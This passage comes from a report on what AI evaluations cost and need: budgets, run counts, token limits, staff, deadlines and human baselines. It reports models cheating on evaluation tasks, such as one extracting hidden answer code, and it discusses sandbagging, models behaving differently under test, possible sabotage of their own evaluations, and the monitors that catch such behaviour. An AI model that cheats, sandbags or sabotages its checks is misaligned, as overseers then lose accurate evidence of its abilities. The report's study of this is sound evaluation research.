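The review provides no basis for ranking types of evaluator, because it did not compare universities with companies or well-funded teams with poorly funded ones, and it excluded benchmarks that companies or nonprofits had released without peer review. It also covered only how people design tests, not how they run them.

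The reviewers did not agree especially well with one another, either. Two of them independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their chance-adjusted agreement averaged 0.524. The scorers in the social-impact study reached 0.75 and 0.83. These numbers are not strictly comparable because the studies used different statistics and asked different questions, but the gap may partly reflect that it is easier to agree on whether a paper describes its method than on whether the method was good. That may also be why researchers have mostly measured how much detail papers report.

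### Why nobody can yet estimate the effect of money or staff

In principle, researchers could collect a few hundred evaluations and fit an equation such as

$$Q_i=\alpha+\beta_1 B_i+\beta_2 T_i+\beta_3 E_i+\beta_4 A_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the quality of evaluation $i$, $B_i$ its budget, $T_i$ the staff time, $E_i$ the staff's relevant experience, $A_i$ the level of access, and $\varepsilon_i$ everything else. Each $\beta$ would estimate how much quality changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. Funders could then compare, say, the value of another engineer with the value of more computing. At the moment, researchers can fill in neither side of the equation.

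Data on inputs such as staff background and resources are missing because evaluators seldom publish them. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues studied, at most three give both. Newer databases do not solve this problem. The shared format that Batzner and colleagues designed has fields for who ran a test, which model they tested, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual answers. Those fields would make it much easier to explain a case like LLaMA 65B, but they do not cover how many people worked on the test or what experience they had.

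Using only the reports that disclose their inputs could bias the estimates, even with a large sample. Teams with spare time are more likely to write long methods sections, and teams that know their work was rushed may prefer not to say so. The complete reports would therefore overrepresent careful teams with time to spare.

People do not agree on how to measure the quality of evaluations. Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, since teams that share a tool such as Docent may also share its errors. A single evaluator can also be consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic ways of scoring 2,160 runs by AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The methods included the benchmark's own scoring program and a language model acting as a judge. When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time,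 but it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of runs. The two methods cannot both be right about the other 43.8%, and these figures do not show which one is wrong. Checking only the judge's consistency would have missed this disagreement.

Psychologists often check a new test by comparing its results with those of an established test of the same trait. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as the established test. They therefore compared benchmarks with one another, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. If two benchmarks both measure refusal of harmful requests, they should rank the models in a similar order. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative.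 Benchmarks that scored answers in the same format tended to agree more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

One of their examples shows that detailed reporting does not make a test valid. BBQ is a common test of social bias, and often the only one that companies report for a new commercial model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may just be reasoning badly. Across the 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests, so even a perfectly documented BBQ evaluation could mostly measure reasoning.

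Desai and colleagues do not treat every weak correlation as a sign of bad work, because "safety" may cover several unrelated traits, in which case two good tests of it could rank models differently. Low agreement between tests therefore does not show which one is worse. A better measure of an evaluator's skill would be a proficiency test, in which the organizers already know the correct answer. Without one, people judge evaluators informally. The people Staufer and colleagues interviewed said they relied on an evaluator's reputation and on their own impressions of its work. A reputation may be deserved, but it can also come from publicity or from access to a famous model, so using it to measure quality would build the effect of money and access into the result.

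Even with full disclosure and an agreed measure of quality, funding, expertise and access would still be correlated. A group with a large budget can hire experienced staff, and experienced staff make developers more willing to grant access. If the same few organizations have the most of all three, a regression cannot separate their effects, however good the data. Brundage and colleagues also note that outside assessments vary greatly in scope, and better-equipped groups can attempt harder questions. A team that spends four months looking for signs of scheming is likely to end with a less certain answer than a student who runs a multiple-choice test in an afternoon. Unless researchers found a way to adjust for the difficulty of the question, they might wrongly conclude that more funding makes evaluations worse.

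## What a computing budget allows an evaluator to show

Computing is the input to an evaluation whose effect on the evidence is best understood. Evaluators can use standard statistics to calculate how many runs they need, and several groups have run experiments on how much computing to allow for each attempt. Most outside evaluators buy computing from the developer or a hosting company, which charges by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent working on a hard task can use millions of tokens.

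### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model succeeds at hacking tasks more often than its predecessor. Each model makes $n$ attempts, each on a different task, and both succeed at a rate near $p$. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, which is roughly the typical size of the chance error, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

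By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The measured difference then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Evaluators also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a real difference. For that, the true gap $d$ must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so $d=2.8\,SE$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

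*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the two models attempt separate sets of tasks.

With $p=0.5$, the most demanding case, the rule becomes $n=4/d^2$. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 runs per model, and a gap of 2 points takes about 10,000.

The price of a comparison depends on the kind of run. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, used over $120,000 of model calls at list prices for more than 55,000 runs, or about $2.20 per run, not counting the cost of its own processors. At that price, the 3,200 runs needed to detect a 5-point difference between two models would cost about $7,000, and the 20,000 runs needed to detect a 2-point difference would cost about $44,000. Long hacking attempts in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) averaged around $10 each.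 At that price, the same two comparisons would cost $32,000 and $200,000, and the larger sum equals Apart Research's entire grant for its work on manipulation.

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. One popular set of programming problems, a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, has only 50 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one pass through it. With $n=50$, the rule gives $d=0.28$, so one pass per model can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more.

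Evaluators can compare two models more precisely without extra computing by giving both the same tasks and analyzing the difference on each one, as Miller recommends. Some tasks are hard for every model, and this method removes that shared variation. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, evaluators need half as many runs.

### Why repeated runs count for less than new tasks

The formula assumes that every run uses a new task. A team with 100 tasks might run each one ten times and report 1,000 runs, but those runs provide much less information than runs on 1,000 different tasks would.

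Miller shows how much less. Repeats reduce the error from the model's own variability but not the error from the choice of tasks. If $x$ is the model's true success rate on a task, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single attempt around that rate, and the team runs each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the final score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2/K}{n}$$

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\sigma^2=1/6$. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks are then as informative as single runs on 250 tasks. Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 tasks would be no more informative than single runs on 300 tasks.

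Real agents show the same pattern. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents on the full 500-task version of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 52.9%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

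Repeats are still useful, partly because evaluators often have no more tasks to run and partly because repeats help show whether a difference on the existing tasks is real or due to chance. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings. The standard deviation between complete runs was often around 1.5 points. Replacing $p(1-p)$ in the sample-size rule with the square of this standard deviation gives about 9 complete runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. With 500 tasks, that means 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent, and the result would apply only to those tasks.

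Researchers often report gains too small to detect on this kind of budget. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found that nine papers on methods that automatically revise the software around a model reported a median advantage of 3.4 points. To detect a gap of that size with 80% power, researchers would need 5 independent runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark, but 23 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

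### Failures too rare to appear

Safety evaluators often hope to see nothing happen. They might give an agent hundreds of ordinary office tasks and check whether it ever deletes files without permission. If the true failure rate is $q$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

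An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The agent could still fail an average of once in 200 runs, since an agent with that failure rate would get through 300 runs without a failure 22% of the time. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 600 runs without a failure.

Even that bound is loose for a widely used product. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail about 100 times in a million. Ruling out that rate would take around 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $66,000 at $2.20 per run or $300,000 at $10.

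The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Repeating one office task three hundred times would show little about other office tasks, for the reason Miller gives, and more runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Red teamers may find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would have missed. But they cannot easily turn their findings into a failure rate, and if they find nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply.

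### How long to let a model try

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop each attempt. Limits on tokens, time or steps keep costs down, and they used to matter little because models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented evidence that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because long attempts overflow a model's working memory, AISI compressed the earlier history during the attempt.

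Success rates rose with larger token budgets for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically use. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve them.

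In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure the success rates precisely. AISI also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software.

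Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* converted the effect into time horizons. A model's horizon here is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

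Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest controlled test, also at AISI, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same tools and instructions on five benchmarks outside security. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without it. The table shows the average gain from extending the budget beyond the upper end of its usual range.

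| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

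The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25%. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalyzed AISI's hacking data, which covered 71 tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

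The scoring was generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and an attempt counted as a success if any one of them was correct. This rule suits hacking, where an intruder can tell whether a break-in has worked, better than medicine, where a patient who receives several answers may not know which one is right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

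How evaluators divide the tokens between attempts also affects scores. Replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones, using the same total number of tokens, raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that a model solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than 3 points, and some of the newest models did worse. A result at a single budget therefore reflects several choices by the evaluator, and skill in elicitation affects how well a team makes them.

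Other studies suggest that a larger budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model ran into its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. The analysis found that substantially more tokens would have brought only negligible improvement. The experiments used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, so they don't contradict AISI's results at 50 million, but they show that a model can run out of tokens without being close to a solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defending a network. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

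An evaluator who stops a test early can still report a valid result if the report states the token budget and treats the score as a minimum. Readers can judge that minimum better if the report also plots the success rate against the number of tokens used. A curve that flattened well before the cutoff suggests that spending more tokens in the same way would add little, while a curve still rising at the cutoff means the evaluator has not found the most the model can do.

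Irregular suggests another guide, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point indicates what a cost-conscious criminal might spend. A government trying to break into a particular network might spend much more, so an evaluator worried about governments should test with larger budgets.

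On a fixed budget, spending more on each run means fewer runs and therefore less statistical precision. With $10,000, a team could buy about 4,500 runs at $2.20 each or 1,000 at $10 each. The cheaper runs would give a narrower margin of error, but they would measure the success rate of a model that had to stop early.

### What evaluations have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Princeton-led project, gives one of the fullest public accounts of an independent evaluation's computing costs. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. OpenAI supplied some credits. Ndzomga found that the cost per task on the leaderboard's 50-task programming benchmark ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. Testing one agent on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks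 cost a median of roughly $800.

Even $40,000 was not enough to test everything. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, on a web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they used a cheaper Claude model instead. Tight budgets can therefore leave new, expensive models untested on some benchmarks. The team also had to discard results it had already paid for after finding that the software for a customer-service benchmark contained some of the test's own examples. A group that had spent its whole budget on the first attempt could not have repeated the test.

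The $40,000 generally covered one run of each combination. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by members of a coalition that promotes shared evaluation data, estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

A lack of money can change what a test measures. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One evaluation costs about $9,500, including grading, according to the article. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, also made a version for groups that could not afford the full one. It costs about $4,200 and grades the agent's code without running it. A score on the cheaper version therefore measures whether the code looks right, which is weaker evidence of research ability than whether it reproduces the results.

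Spending more does not guarantee better evidence. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by two points. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This result is compatible with AISI's because most of the models predated the change that AISI observed in November 2025, and the setting controlled how much a model reasoned rather than how long it could keep working.

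Evaluators can cut costs by selecting tasks carefully. Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, since these best separate strong agents from weak ones. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings, but the remaining tasks predicted actual scores much less well, especially for agents built with unfamiliar software. Less accurate score predictions are acceptable for a leaderboard but risky for a safety test, where the question is often whether a model can do something at all. The filter also discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

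An evaluator can afford high token limits if it accepts wide margins of error. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. A small nonprofit could pay that for several models a year, but it would struggle to pay for thousands of long attempts covering several kinds of risk.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On that trend, a year later the $200,000 comparison would cost about $15,000, which small evaluators might be able to afford.

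Testing abilities that models already have gets cheaper over time, but testing the newest models gets more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) analyzed past and current prices for running benchmarks. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were larger and did more reasoning. If the lower rate of increase continued, an evaluator who spent $200,000 comparing this year's best models would need $600,000 to compare next year's.

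Those rates come from data up to 2025 and may have changed, but AISI's work gives a reason to expect costs to keep rising at the frontier. Across hacking and software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI puts the requirement at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. As models master short tasks, evaluators have to add longer ones to find their limits, which can cancel out a fall in the price per token. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that accurate tests of security skills were becoming prohibitively expensive to build as they used more computing.

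Some evidence suggests that an evaluator with a low budget can still track progress. An analysis by Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every three months, even after excluding models that exceeded strict cost limits. If this is right, recent gains did not come simply from spending more. The analysis's author acknowledges that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more economical than they are. Even an evaluator who correctly measures the rate of progress on a small budget can badly underestimate what the best models can do now, as the difference between 2 hours and 14 hours shows.

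An evaluator who waits a year for lower prices may also be too late to influence a model's release. By then, many more people may have access to the capability being tested. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. Epoch's Ben Cottier makes the same connection in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, and estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. An attack that only a well-funded group can afford today may be within an ordinary criminal's budget next year, so a costly test now can give warning.

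## Staff hours, deadlines and human participants

Paying for more runs does not fix every weakness in an evaluation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI used 80%. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. More runs of the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. To get a better estimate, people would have to repair the tasks that allow cheating or write new ones.

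Reading transcripts can also change a result without any new runs. In November 2025, METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, some of which required tools that the model did not have. Excluding those tasks raised the estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The lower figure already reflected a reduction of about an hour, because staff had confirmed that 14 apparent successes were cheating and counted them as failures. Each correction moved the estimate by more than a quarter. Neither changed METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk, but either might have if the model had been closer to a dangerous threshold.

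### How many people an evaluation needs

For *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues asked experts to estimate the staff needed to audit one advanced model or one major update. They received 11 responses: three from AI developers, three from regulators' audit teams, two from universities and three from nonprofits that audit AI. Respondents estimated how many full-time staff each part of an audit requires, for how many weeks, and with what access. The published estimates cover practice in early 2024 and the staff auditors would need one to three years later if the risks proved serious. The table gives a selection, with ranges showing 80% confidence intervals.

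| Part of the audit | Staff in early 2024 | Staff needed in 1–3 years | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting quality management | 1 | 1–3 | 2–8 weeks |
| Benchmarks with hand-written prompts | Under 3 | 2–5 | 1 week |
| Security tests of the company | Under 5 | 2–5 | 1 month |
| Studies of how people use the model | Under 5 | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of effects on society | 1–5 | 10–100 | 1 month |
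| Judging the evidence from model tests | Under 2 | 3–20 | 1 month |

Red teaming by weapons experts and eliciting dangerous behavior were also estimated to take 10–100 people a month each. An evaluator who did all four kinds of work with this estimate would need 40–400 people for a month. Even the low end is more than the 25 technical staff that METR listed in November 2026.

These figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. Only eleven people responded, and the paper does not show their individual answers, so readers can't tell whether developers gave lower numbers than nonprofits. Stein and colleagues, who call their capacity estimates rough, assume elsewhere in the paper that a single threat would need up to a dozen auditors, which is near the bottom of the range. The respondents said the uncertainty came from differences in how much testing software already exists, how new the ability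 is, and how deeply the auditors investigate.

The one-to-three-year forecasts covered 2025 to 2027, so we can now compare them with some actual practice. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI involves six people for four months, or 24 person-months, which is within the forecast range for one kind of model test. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developer, according to the terms reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. The pilot only weakly confirms the forecast, because the team's size may reflect what Apollo could spare and what OpenAI would accept more than what the work requires.

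### How long evaluators get before a release

The EU code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and AEF-1 describes that much time as often necessary for substantially new systems. Evaluators usually get much less. Most of the figures below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to compile the list from developers' and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the entries. The last row comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

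| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
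| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Astra | 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model exactly four weeks before the release but spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The list may not be typical, since developers often don't disclose how much time outside evaluators had. AISI, which is also on the list, got no more time than the nonprofits despite its much larger staff.

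The worksheet's respondents thought that two to five people could run a set of hand-prompted benchmarks in a week. But the low estimate for expert red teaming was ten people for a month, or about 200 person-days. Fitting that into the four days SecureBio had with Astra would require 50 people, all starting on the first day.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. The paper bases this judgment on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. No known experiment has given evaluators different deadlines for the same model and compared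 their findings.

Accounts from two evaluators suggest that short deadlines limit what they can assess. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment after agreeing to five business days, and then received only four.

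An evaluator with two weeks of access to a model can have much less time to test the final version. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR never completed a fully fair comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's. It attributed this partly to its infrastructure, so a later deadline might not have been enough.

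Evaluators accept these terms because they have little power to refuse them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A small group busy with another project may lose part of that time before it can start.

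Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer has to supervise outsiders for longer and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing something different from what the public gets. One solution is to separate the schedule from releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had an assessment window of February 16 to March 16 and covered models in use inside four companies. Another solution is a legal minimum. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait at least 10 days before using a new version internally for anything except safety tests. The wait could rise to perhaps 90 days, because problems in more capable models may take longer to appear.

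### The cost of human baselines

Evaluators cannot speed up a human baseline, because people have to do the tasks at their own pace. METR's time horizons depend on such baselines. For most of its tasks, METR estimates how long a person needs based on contractors who completed them.

Human baselines become expensive to collect as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours. By June 2026, it was reporting that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. Collecting baselines for 50 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting every task, would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people would get the work done sooner but wouldn't reduce the total cost, and some of them would fail or give up.

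A human baseline doesn't depend on which model is being tested, so evaluators can prepare it between releases and reuse it until the tasks become too easy for models. Steady funding suits this work better than a contract for one release. SecureBio, for example, is part of a group with a three-year EU contract to test for biological and other weapons risks, which includes comparing AI systems with human experts.

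### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift study can't be prepared in the same way, because the participants need to use the model itself. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* says such studies provide strong evidence of real-world risk but are hard to fit into the time before a release.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

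The trial needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment, with separate spaces for the two groups. An ethics board approved the protocol, and every participant completed safety training and four hours of training in using AI. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants received hourly pay plus a bonus for finishing, and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attended 37 on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, or roughly 11 years of full-time work for one person. That total excludes the time the researchers spent designing the tasks, running the laboratory and analyzing the results.

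The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis they designed afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

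The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time in the laboratory, which would make them even slower. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to them.

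The trial began on June 26, 2025, with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, but participants had little time left to use them. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session and 13 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then, developers had already replaced the models in the trial. The results were still useful for interpreting faster tests, because the models had done well on written biology benchmarks and the trial gave evidence that those scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

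### Whether AI agents can replace staff hours

AI tools already save evaluators some reading. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27 (7%), so staff could concentrate on those, and they confirmed 14 cases. In a separate check on known examples of cheating by other models, the monitor caught 95%. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says similar automated review found many cases of cheating by GPT-5 and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Agents that can do weeks of programming could presumably build much of the software for a new test, which would help most when a deadline is short.

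The 95% figure comes from examples that people had already found, so it may not hold for new kinds of cheating. METR's monitor was also less reliable at detecting deliberate underperformance. It caught 79% of artificial examples, and all seven runs it flagged for this in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation were false alarms. The work of more capable agents still needs checking. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight*, agents that analyzed transcripts in a six-day investigation at OpenAI in 2026 left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident, and their output gave the human investigators more to read.

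Using a model to help test itself adds another risk. O'Brien notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for evaluating those same models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage the test. Outside evaluators could reduce that risk by using a different developer's model, but people would still need to check its work. None of these accounts measures how many staff hours automation saved after subtracting the time spent checking.

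Automation helps least with studies that need human participants. Agents could recruit people, schedule sessions and analyze the data for a trial like the biology one, but they could not replace the 153 novices, because the trial tested what people can do. They also could not make the cells grow faster.

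## Which skills and professional backgrounds matter

More staff time improves an evaluation only if the staff can recognize its flaws. A security engineer might notice that a hacking task requires a tool the model doesn't have, but miss a mistake in a chemistry question. The table lists the skills needed at each main stage of an evaluation.

| Stage | Most relevant skill | What can go wrong without it | Kind of evidence |
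|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and answers | Subject knowledge | Correct responses count as wrong | Re-checks of published questions |
| Elicitation | Software engineering | The model looks weaker than it is | Scores for one model under different setups |
| Red teaming | Adversarial skill, knowledge of users | Failures go unnoticed | Practitioners' reports |
| Analyzing scores | Statistics | Chance differences look real | Reviews of published papers |
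| Studying effects on people | Social-science methods | The test measures the wrong thing | Comparisons of benchmarks, practitioners' views |
| Judging a company's practices | Law, risk management | The evaluator checks the wrong requirement | Practitioners' views |

The evidence is strongest for subject knowledge, because researchers have rechecked a well-known set of questions and counted the errors. The evidence for law and risk management is mostly opinion.

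### Subject knowledge and the errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how they made it. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone whose question they accepted could be a co-author of the paper.

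The organizers first tested each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models had failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then gave each question one to three reviews, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

The answer to one of the paper's sample questions may not be easy to verify, although the paper describes every answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. The question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A reviewer with a biology degree could tell whether the question is clear, but checking the number would probably mean finding the right anatomical study.

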